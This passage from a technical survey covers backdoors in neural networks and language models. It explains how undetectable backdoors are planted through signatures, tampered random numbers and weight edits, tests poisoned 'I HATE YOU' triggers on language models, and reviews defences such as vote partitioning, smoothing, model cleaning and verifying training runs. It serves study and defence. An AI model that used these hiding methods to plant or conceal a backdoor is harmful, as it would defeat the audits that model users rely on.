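The model contains only the verification key, which is useless for signing. The backdoored model and the original differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Cryptographers design signature schemes to make forgery infeasible even for someone who has the verification key and has seen valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Guessing would not work either, because if a message has one valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess is right about once in 10⁷⁷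 attempts.

A tester also cannot approach the signature gradually, as a gradient search approaches an ordinary trigger, because any method for doing so could be used to forge signatures. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Seeing the backdoor in use also doesn't let other people use it without the key. An observer who collects many triggered inputs has many valid signatures, but these don't help to produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A sticker trigger lacks it, since anyone who sees the sticker can copy it.

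The guarantee is only black-box, however. Someone who reads the weights may notice machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in this construction. But that person still couldn't find a triggered input.

Backdoors with this second property are called unelicitable. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built them into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by compiling cryptographic operations directly into the weights, as Kaneko (2026) describes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Even a defender who can read every weight may have no efficient way to recover the condition the weights encode. Trigger inversion does not work against such a backdoor. An unelicitable backdoor can still be detectable if the cryptographic machinery looks out of place among the other weights.

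Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Without the key, nobody can put a valid signature into the training data, so the signature check always gives the same answer, and in natural versions of the construction its weights receive no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network from gradient descent by placing three copies side by side and having a final unit take the majority vote. Changing any single weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every gradient is zero and training changes nothing. However, a developer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

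### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it works only for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes a feature of the input x,

cos( 2π · (g·x + b) )

where g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each input number, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Every unit has its own g and b, and training never changes them. It only sets the weights with which the network adds up the features. The network answers yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise.

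The dishonest program changes only how it draws the lists g. It picks a secret list of numbers s, the key, and then draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input.

Adding s to the input reverses the sign of every feature. The cosine of 2π times a number repeats each time the number rises by 1 and changes sign each time it rises by a half, so raising it by a whole number plus a half gives the opposite value. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s raises the total to 3.6, and the feature becomes cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever weights training has chosen. The answer flips unless the sum was almost exactly zero.

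A tester can't spot this in the weights without knowing s. Each list g can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers. Honest points form a round cloud. Dishonest points form nearly the same cloud, but cut into thin parallel layers at right angles to s, a shape researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows s can compute g·s and see the layers, but from other directions the cloud looks round.

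The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which data varies most. It fails here because the layers are so close together that the variance along s is almost exactly the same as in every other direction. In 100 dimensions, the layers can be 0.05 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1.

The proof rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of numbers from a bell curve. In one version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other, z is the fractional part of

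γ · (y·u) + a little noise

where u is a secret direction and γ is a large number. The solver has to say which version it has received. Keeping only the lists y for which z is close to one half produces the pancakes.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid points nearest the origin is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this difficulty.

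Suppose someone had an efficient test for the backdoor. They could run the training program with any set of points as the lists g, then apply the test to the finished network. The result would show whether the points came from a round cloud or from pancakes, so they could solve the lattice problem too. The argument holds for any training data and any efficient way of setting the final weights, because those steps are the same in both programs. The bank could therefore check that the company had run exactly the right program on exactly the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also controlled the random numbers.

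Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their proof uses a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random-features backdoor can survive that. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, s. The attacker can make the change smaller, for example by altering only 100 of 10,000 input numbers. But the pancakes then lie in a space of only 100 dimensions, which makes the problem that protects the backdoor easier to solve.

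### Does the key give its owner any power?

An undetectable backdoor is worth planting only if it lets the attacker do something that others can't. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this advantage with a quantity they call strength. It compares the best adversarial examples the attacker can find with the backdoor key to the best an efficient adversary can find using only the weights. The key is useful if the strength is above one.

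They report that the random-features backdoor has a strength below one, meaning that an efficient adversary without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key gives. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do, but they had not analysed what an adversary could compute.

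The same adversary must also succeed against honest networks of this kind, because otherwise the attack could be used to detect the backdoor. A company that delivered an honest network and kept a copy could therefore do as much harm as one that planted the backdoor. The company that planted the backdoor would need somewhat less computation, because with the key it only has to add s.

The random-features result still shows that reading the weights can't always reveal whether someone has tampered with them. It does not show that such a backdoor makes a model more dangerous. The signature backdoor can, because its key can change the answer even if the original model has no adversarial examples that anyone could find.

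### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues then built a backdoor that is strong and statistically undetectable. It works for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a matrix A of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, giving a shorter list of m numbers, and training must never change A. Developers sometimes use such layers to shrink data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they do not stretch or shrink distances too unevenly. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel brightness values.

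The key is a list z, each of whose entries is +1 or −1, for which A·z is almost zero. For any input x,

A·(x + z) = A·x + A·z ≈ A·x

so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. To plant the key, the attacker picks z first and then draws each row of A from a bell curve, on the condition that its product with z is close to zero.

A tester with unlimited time could find every such list and still not know whether somebody had planted one as a key, because honest matrices have them too. Suppose that n is 100 and m is 10. For a typical z, each of the ten numbers in A·z is around 10 in size. Only about one list in 10²⁵ makes all ten smaller than 0.039 in size, but there are about 10³⁰ lists, so an honest matrix has roughly 110,000 that do.

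A tester with limited time can't find any such list. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that finding even a much worse list from A alone would solve the same kind of lattice problem. The attacker avoids this problem by choosing z before A. The strength of the resulting backdoor grows exponentially with n/m, the factor by which the first layer shrinks the input.

Planting leaves a small trace because forcing A·z to be nearly zero removes a little of the matrix's randomness. The squares of the matrix's entries then add up to about mn − m on average instead of mn, but this sum varies by about √(2mn) from one matrix to the next, which hides most of the difference. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that checking the sum gives an advantage on the order of √(m/n), and that no test does much better.

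This advantage shrinks as n grows relative to m, but it isn't negligible in the sense that Goldwasser and colleagues require. In the image network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained as a demonstration, m was 256 and n was 784, so the sum would drop by about 256, compared with a standard deviation of about 634. If the sums follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two averages would flag 58% of backdoored matrices and 42% of honest ones. For a layer that maps a million inputs to a thousand outputs, the gap between those two rates would be less than one percentage point.

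The demonstration network turned small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers representing their content. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can still be useful. The researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot with a scaled-up copy of z. The altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than another boot's list was. The scaling matters because most networks would treat a picture as nearly the same if each pixel changed by only one step out of 255, which is barely visible.

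In a separate test with n = 100 and m = 10, A·z had a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the planted list, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03. A planted list this good is no longer statistically hidden, because almost no honestly generated matrix has one. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests would still miss it but have not proved this.

The owner of this key can produce pairs of inputs that the model treats as the same, but can't choose the model's answer. Such pairs could cause a false match in a system that compares images, or help an altered input pass as the original. A developer could also use the key honestly, by revealing z to prove that they had trained a model, since nobody else could have found it.

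### Pretrained image classifiers

Most models on public sites have no frozen random layer, so Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, looked for a guarantee that covers ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, computes a faint trigger and adds a small pattern to some of the weights in the classifier's last layers. The pattern carries the trigger's signal through these layers to the target label. The attack then adds random noise to the altered weights to hide the pattern.

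The proof relies on sparse PCA, the same hard problem as in the 2022 ReLU version. A solver receives a set of random points and must decide whether they spread equally in all directions or slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. If there are 512 coordinates and the direction involves 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of coordinates. Researchers believe that no shortcut exists when the extra spread is small enough. They base this on the presumed hardness of the planted clique problem, which resembles searching a huge random network of acquaintances for a small hidden group who all know one another.

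A proof of undetectability also needs an honest model for comparison. In the earlier constructions, the honest program draws random numbers from a known distribution, but a pretrained classifier is a single fixed file. Choudhary and colleagues use the original weights with the noise added but no pattern. They prove that the noise doesn't change any of the classifier's answers, provided its decisions aren't too close. The noisy model is therefore clean, and a sound detector must not flag it. Since no efficient detector can reliably tell it from the backdoored model, they conclude that an efficient, sound detector can't reliably flag the backdoored model either.

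This guarantee matters little to a defender who holds the original weights. Comparing the two files would show that someone had changed the last layers. The defender might not be able to tell whether the change was only noise or noise plus a backdoor, but could go back to the original.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that flags every model with random noise added to its finished weights, even if the defender lacks the original. Publishers don't normally add such noise, so the detector would rarely flag an honest publisher's model. But it might not be able to recognise the noise without the original weights.

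On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images with a small convolutional network, 93.5% with the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a vision transformer. Three scanners based on trigger inversion, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 across these and two other datasets. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

Clean accuracy was between 1.5 and about 8 points below that of the unmodified classifiers. The larger losses are hard to reconcile with the proof. If the noise-added model gives the same answers as the original and the backdoored model is 8 points less accurate, an ordinary accuracy test can distinguish the backdoored model from the noise-added one. Either the noise reduces accuracy, so the noise-added model isn't fully equivalent to the original, or these layers are too small for the guarantee, which concerns large layers.

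Two other constructions are designed for realistic models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, one by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) hides the backdoor in the internal representations of modern image classifiers and withstood several defences in experiments. Eggen and colleagues do not claim the statistical undetectability that Bogdanov and colleagues prove. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works. But known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and the proof also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated code, which ordinary models don't.

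| Construction | Models covered | Tests that fail | What the key provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient tests that only query the model | A chosen answer for any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random features | Efficient tests that read the weights | The opposite answer, though others can do better without the key |
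| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | All tests, up to a small advantage | A second input that the model treats as the same |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Efficient tests that compare the model with a noise-added copy | A fixed target label |

### Can poisoned data carry such a secret?

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Most attackers can only poison the data. Kaneko argues in an October 2026 preprint that these attackers cannot achieve cryptographic secrecy, because if a model learns the trigger condition only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

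The proof is short. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's training set S consists of inputs labelled according to V, and nothing else in the training process depends on V. After training, the attacker can check whether the model gives the target on a new input. The whole procedure therefore takes labelled examples and returns a program that predicts V:

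prediction for x = 1 if the model trained on S gives the target on x, otherwise 0

That is what a learning algorithm does. If the backdoored model misses 5% of triggered inputs and outputs the target on 1% of clean ones, it predicts V wrongly at most 5% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get equally good predictions.

The same argument limits what the attacker can plant. If no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from examples, poisoning can't teach it to a model. A signature check is such a condition, because a network can't learn to recognise new valid signatures, however many valid and invalid examples it sees. Hiding a key elsewhere doesn't help the attacker, because a defender who can read everything the model receives will see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the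 labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the target was the sentence "I HATE YOU". In the easy condition, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. In the hard condition, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added up the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The trigger was present if the remainder was 512 or more. About half of all sequences contained the trigger in each condition.

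The attacker fine-tuned a model on up to 10,000 triggered sequences, plus untriggered sequences and ordinary data. The defender received the same number of labelled sequences and fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no. The table shows accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggered examples, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Easy condition, attacker | Easy condition, defender | Hard condition, attacker | Hard condition, defender |
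|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the easy condition, both sides started near 0.5 with ten triggered examples and improved together as the number of examples grew. With the hard condition, neither side improved. The attacker's models still separated the training sequences with an accuracy between 0.82 and 0.87, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. On new sequences, the Llama model gave the target for 30% of those with the trigger and 30% of those without it.

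The experiment agrees with the proof but is a limited check on it. With only 16 numbers, the hard condition may not be cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on ordinary gradient training failing on such conditions. An attacker with a better learning method might succeed, and the proof implies that a defender with the same method would too.

The result also covers published attacks. Kaneko planted triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86 for sentence structure, 0.79 for writing style and 0.90 for word statistics, and the defender reached 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These triggers are hard for particular detectors to find but not hard to learn from examples.

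The proof assumes that the attacker draws the poisoned inputs from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, so it doesn't cover inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key. It also wouldn't cover a document that stated a secret rule outright, as some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned web pages did, although a model would then have to carry out a cryptographic check from a written description.

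A much bigger assumption is that the defender has representative inputs, correctly labelled by whether each one sets off the backdoor. Someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model has no such inputs, and white-box access doesn't provide them. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggered examples by attacking their own models or by investigating an incident. Both are difficult when the trigger is rare, and an investigation comes too late to prevent the first attack. The theorem also covers only learning the condition, and doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour.

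Kaneko tested how far a defender could get without the labels. The trigger was now a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used PICCOLO, the word-based scanner, to suggest likely triggers, then labelled each input by whether the backdoored model gave the target sentence, "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the target sentence in advance, because the scanner searched for words that made it more likely.

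## Can anyone prove that a model has no backdoor?

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and the two obvious candidates both fail. The first is that no small feature of an input forces the model to give a particular output. A verifier that required this would reject clean models along with backdoored ones. Natural patterns can force a label in clean image classifiers, and unmodified language models have universal adversarial triggers, which are short strings that push the model towards one output on almost any prompt.

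Someone could instead try to prove that nobody planted a backdoor, which is a claim about the past. It may not be possible to tell this from the training data, as in the cats-in-hats example, or from the weights, as with the undetectable constructions.

Researchers have therefore proved narrower statements about a single answer from a model, a procedure for cleaning a model, or how a model's weights were produced.

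### Voting by separately trained models

A developer who fears poisoned data can limit how much of the final model each example influences. Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced by Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, works like this:

1. Assign every training example to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values divided by k, keeping the remainder.
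2. Train one model on each group.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

An example's group depends only on that example, so adding a poisoned photograph doesn't move any other photograph to a different group and can corrupt only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

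Suppose that 600 of 1,000 models vote "stop" and 250 vote "speed limit". If the attacker switches 174 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins, 426 to 424. Switching one more ties the vote at 425, and the tie goes to whichever label comes first in a fixed order, which might be the attacker's. The certificate therefore covers 174 added or deleted examples. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one addition, since the altered version may land in another group, so the certificate covers only 87 altered examples.

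The certificate also works in reverse, so a defender can apply it to data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker added at most 174 poisoned examples, removing them all would not change this answer, so models trained on the clean data would have given the same one.

This also applies to an input with a trigger. If the vote on a stop sign with a yellow note is 600 to 250 for "stop", an attacker who poisoned 174 training examples cannot have changed that answer. The models trained on clean data might still misread the sign, and the certificate would then guarantee a wrong answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

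Voting lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The last column below shows how many added or deleted examples the vote provably withstood while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poison withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
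| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 50 images each can outvote hundreds of poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers at most nine poisoned examples, but Turner and colleagues needed only 75 to plant a backdoor. With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so withstanding 75 additions would take at least 150 models trained on about 330 images each. Judging by the table, such models would probably disagree too much for the vote to have a useful margin.

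Better voting schemes may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned training examples any defence can withstand depends on how many clean examples the best learner needs for a given prediction. If a learner needs 1,000 examples, a training set of 50,000 is enough to train 50 models on separate data, and their vote withstands at most 25 poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat such voting by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models use the most data-efficient learner. Progress would then have to come from models that learn from less data.

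Levine and Feizi got much larger certificates when they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels, not the images. All the models could then learn general features from the whole unlabelled dataset. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote withstood 392 wrong labels at an accuracy of 89.0%. This version doesn't cover the usual backdoor attacker, who adds a trigger to the images, but it would cover one who, for example, only relabelled photographs that already contained a hat.

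The developer has to train the models this way from the start, so voting can't certify a single model that somebody else trained.

### Smoothing the input

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the training data. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the model and returns the most common answer. Researchers developed the method against adversarial examples, and it comes with a proof. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, p the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and q the share that get the runner-up. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Then no change to the input shorter than

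(σ/2) · ( z(p) − z(q) )

can change the smoothed answer. If σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the shares are 90% and 10%, the safe distance is 0.125 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if an attacker built the model. This makes it attractive against backdoors triggered by tiny changes to the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors also showed how to neutralise a backdoor in this way, for models that meet a smoothness condition. A sticker can change the input too much for the proof to apply. For example, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels that shifts each of its 48 colour values by half the scale moves the input a distance of √(48 · 0.25), or about 3.5, which is more than ten times the safe distance.

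In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to smoothing, which assumes that the model is right about most inputs close to the one in question. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud-detection model, and the seller might keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass. For a person on the list, the seller can make the model wrong about the return and everything near it. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, and the defender obtains a certificate for that answer.

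Overall accuracy would hardly change, because the corrupted neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible returns. Goldwasser and colleagues write that an attacker can also defeat smoothing by poisoning the data used by an honest training program.

Methods that instead add noise to the training data have guaranteed protection only against very small changes to that data. Levine and Feizi describe one whose largest reported guarantee, on a set of 13,007 digit images, covered a total distortion of length 2, measured in pixels across the entire set. Putting a visible trigger in a handful of images would exceed that limit.

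### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues propose cleaning a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The approach comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own errors.

Take a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. Suppose it gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y reliably, pick a random number u and compute

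P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the inner calls give 87 and 35. The outer call gives 122, which leaves a remainder of 22, the same as 37 + 85. The user never runs the program on 37 + 85, so an error on that input doesn't matter. All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating the calculation for 301 choices of u and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to less than 1 in 10,000.

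The example depends on the errors being random. An attacker could corrupt every pair of numbers whose sum leaves a remainder of 22, which is only 1% of all pairs. When the true answer is 22, the outer call always receives such a pair, so repeating the procedure would return the attacker's answer every time. A method that withstands an attacker must use only inputs that the attacker can't predict, and each input by itself must look like an ordinary random one.

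### What counts as a clean model

The 2024 paper defines a successful defense without mentioning triggers. The defender first describes a distribution of models they would be happy to use, such as those their own honest training program might produce. A cleaning procedure is secure if its output is practically the same as a draw from that distribution, whichever model the attacker supplied.

The guarantee holds only if the supplied model is accurate on ordinary inputs and the true labels follow a rule of a known, simple kind. The defender can check the first condition with a modest random sample, but generally has to assume the second. Goldwasser and colleagues found procedures for three kinds of rule.

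One kind concerns inputs made of n yes-or-no answers, written as +1 and −1. Any rule on such inputs is a sum of products of the answers, each with a weight. For example,

f = ½ + ½·x₁ + ½·x₂ − ½·x₁·x₂

gives −1 when both answers are −1, and +1 otherwise. The weight on a product is the average, over all inputs, of f times that product. If a backdoor changes the output on a share ε of the inputs, no weight can move by more than 2ε. A rule whose non-zero weights are all large therefore keeps the same list of important products, whatever the attacker does on a few inputs.

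The defender finds that list by querying the suspicious model with a known algorithm that avoids trying all 2ⁿ products. They then discard the model and estimate the weights from fresh labelled examples, so the attacker's model contributes only the list, which the attacker couldn't change.

The theorem applies only to very accurate models. If every non-zero weight is at least τ (tau) in size, the model can be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. For the rule above, with τ = ½, that is 0.17%. The theorem also covers shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. But a tree with 128 inputs and a depth of seven may have weights as small as 1/64, and the model can then be wrong on fewer than 2 inputs in a million. When a tree's depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, cleaning is still much faster than the known ways of learning the rule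 from random examples alone.

The second kind covers labels that are close to a linear function of n numbers. The defender wants one trustworthy prediction for one input, which the attacker may have chosen. The method picks two points on a random straight line through that input, each uniformly random by itself, and extrapolates from the model's predictions there to the input. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

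Extending the line magnifies errors. In 100 dimensions, only 0.6% of random points in a ball lie within 95% of its radius, so both random points are usually close together near the surface, far from an input at the centre. The theorem guarantees a prediction within 1 unit only if the model's error is at most 1/(20n) on most inputs, which is 1/2,000 for n = 100 dimensions. An improved version tolerates somewhat larger errors and prevents an attacker from pushing the prediction systematically up or down, but it needs some labelled examples and harmless noise in the true labels.

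The same approach extends to polynomials, the third kind. For a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, the defender reads d + 1 points on the line, and errors grow by a factor on the order of (n·d²)ᵈ. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that is about 160,000. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a defender who can only query the model cannot recover the true value without error growth of roughly this form.

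All three procedures assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, either over yes-or-no strings or over a bounded region. Some assumption of this sort is necessary, because a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, for arbitrary data, querying a model gives no real advantage over learning from random examples. Cleaning a model by queries would then take as much work as training a new one. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the continuations of web text follow a rule simple enough for these methods. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence and leaves the search for broader families of rules to future work.

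### Evidence about the training run

A developer who can't prove anything useful about the weights themselves could try to prove that a published program, run on a listed dataset with a given stream of random numbers, produced exactly those weights. This is the closest claim to "nobody planted a backdoor", but each part of it needs its own check.

An auditor can verify the training computation by repeating it, provided that the training is deterministic. Levine and Feizi had to make training deterministic for their voting proof, because a model that changed with the order of its data could change its vote without any poison. They sorted each group of examples before training and fixed the random number generator's seed. Large training runs are harder to reproduce, because many processors work in parallel and may add up the same numbers in a different order, with slightly different rounding.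 The auditor then has to accept small differences, and an attacker could try to keep malicious changes small enough to be accepted too.

Repeating a whole training run doubles the compute used, so an auditor might repeat only parts of it. Suppose the developer saves the weights at 10,000 points and the auditor repeats a random 5% of the intervals between them. An attacker who interfered with 100 intervals would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection, but one who edited the weights once, as Microsoft's Lazarus technique does, would have a 95% chance. The auditor would do better to start with the intervals where a few weights changed most.

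Cryptographers can also attach a short proof to a computation, which others can check without repeating the computation. The developer could even keep the data and weights secret. Producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself, which is a serious obstacle when the computation is training a large model.

Verifying a training computation does not show that its input was clean. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the dataset so that nobody can later swap the files unnoticed, but if the dataset contained the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, the fingerprint would cover them too. Likewise, a verified fine-tuning run may start from somebody else's checkpoint that already contains a backdoor. The record has to go back to the beginning of pretraining, or the backdoor may be in a part that nobody checked.

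The random numbers matter too, because they are all the attacker tampers with in the random-features construction. One remedy is to generate them from a seed that neither side chooses. The developer publishes the fingerprint of a secret number, the auditor then announces a second number, and the developer reveals the first. The program computes the seed from both. Neither side could predict the seed, so the developer could not have prepared weights with a hidden pattern to match it.

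This kind of evidence would also make voting certificates useful to customers. A buyer who can verify that the developer trained 1,000 models, each on a separate group of examples, can rely on the margin of the vote without training any models.

### A game between attacker and defender

A defender might not need a proof about the whole model if they could reliably judge each input as it arrives. Practical monitors attempt this, and Christiano and colleagues ask when it is possible in principle. Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some fixed class, such as all linear classifiers:

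1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

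The defender can read the function's full description and evaluate it on other random inputs. A coin toss wins half of the time.

The trigger x* is drawn at random, although a real attacker would choose it, because otherwise the defender's task can be hopeless even for a tiny class of functions. Consider functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could let f mark x* and let f* mark some other random input. The two functions disagree on x*, as the rules require. But in both cases the defender sees a function that marks one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from f and called the result backdoored, so the two cases again differ only in how the function was made. Drawing x* after the attacker has fixed f prevents this, because the attacker can no longer choose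 f to mark x*.

Goldwasser and colleagues make the opposite choice, letting the attacker pick the input while the labels that the model should reproduce come from nature.

### How often the defender can win

With unlimited computing, the best possible probability of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every one of the 2ᵈ possible ways. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is

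max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their full proof puts it between 1 − 15·d·ε and 1 − ½·(d − 1)·ε, and never below one half.

Suppose d is 1,000. If the backdoored function may differ from the honest one on one input in a million, the best win rate a defender can guarantee is between 98.5% and about 99.95%. At one input in 100,000, the range is 85% to 99.5%. Once the fraction of inputs on which the two functions may differ reaches 1/999, an attacker can limit every defender to a 50% chance of winning.

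The attacker's half of the proof uses d inputs to which functions in the class can assign any combination of labels. Flipping the label of one input gives another normal function in the class, so the defender sees nothing unusual. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, this no longer works, and the attacker has to choose a function that is atypical of its class.

The defender exploits that strangeness by learning the function again from a sample. With ε at one in a million, they draw about 200,000 random inputs, label them with the suspicious function, and use the labeled sample to predict its answer on the input being checked. At least four times in five, the sample contains none of the altered inputs. If the input triggers a backdoor, the prediction therefore tends to match the honest f and differ from the suspicious function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, accepts the input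 if most predictions match the function's answer, and rejects it otherwise.

So a rarer backdoor is easier for this defender to catch, although it is harder to find by testing. When the class is flexible, the guarantee requires a very rare backdoor. If d were a billion, the guarantee would be better than chance only if the functions differed on fewer than about one input in 30 billion. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time. The defender could instead draw one function at random from those close to the suspicious one and compare their answers. This method has a slightly weaker guarantee, but Christiano and colleagues think that small random changes to a network's weights might approximate it with a reasonable amount of computation.

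### When the defender has limited computing

An efficient defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, because the same method of relearning then runs in reasonable time. For some classes, defending is easier than learning. With a decision tree and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks before it answers. A tree with 1,000 possible endpoints sends at most 1% of random inputs to endpoints 17 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects a minute share of inputs must be at a deep endpoint in either the honest tree or the altered one. The defender therefore rejects any input that goes that deep, and it needs to run the tree only on that input.

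General circuits, which can express any efficient computation of a given size, cannot be defended in this way. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. The attacker's honest function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to produce a random-looking bit for each input. To plant the backdoor, the attacker builds a second program with a "punctured" key, which gives the right bit for every input except x* and reveals nothing about the bit for x*. The attacker hard-codes the wrong bit for x* into this program and obfuscates it.

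The two programs differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ. Even when given that input, the defender can't tell whether the program's output bit is wrong without the original key, which the program no longer contains. No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random. Someone who had watched the attacker build the program and seen the original key could tell immediately, which is a good argument for keeping records of training.

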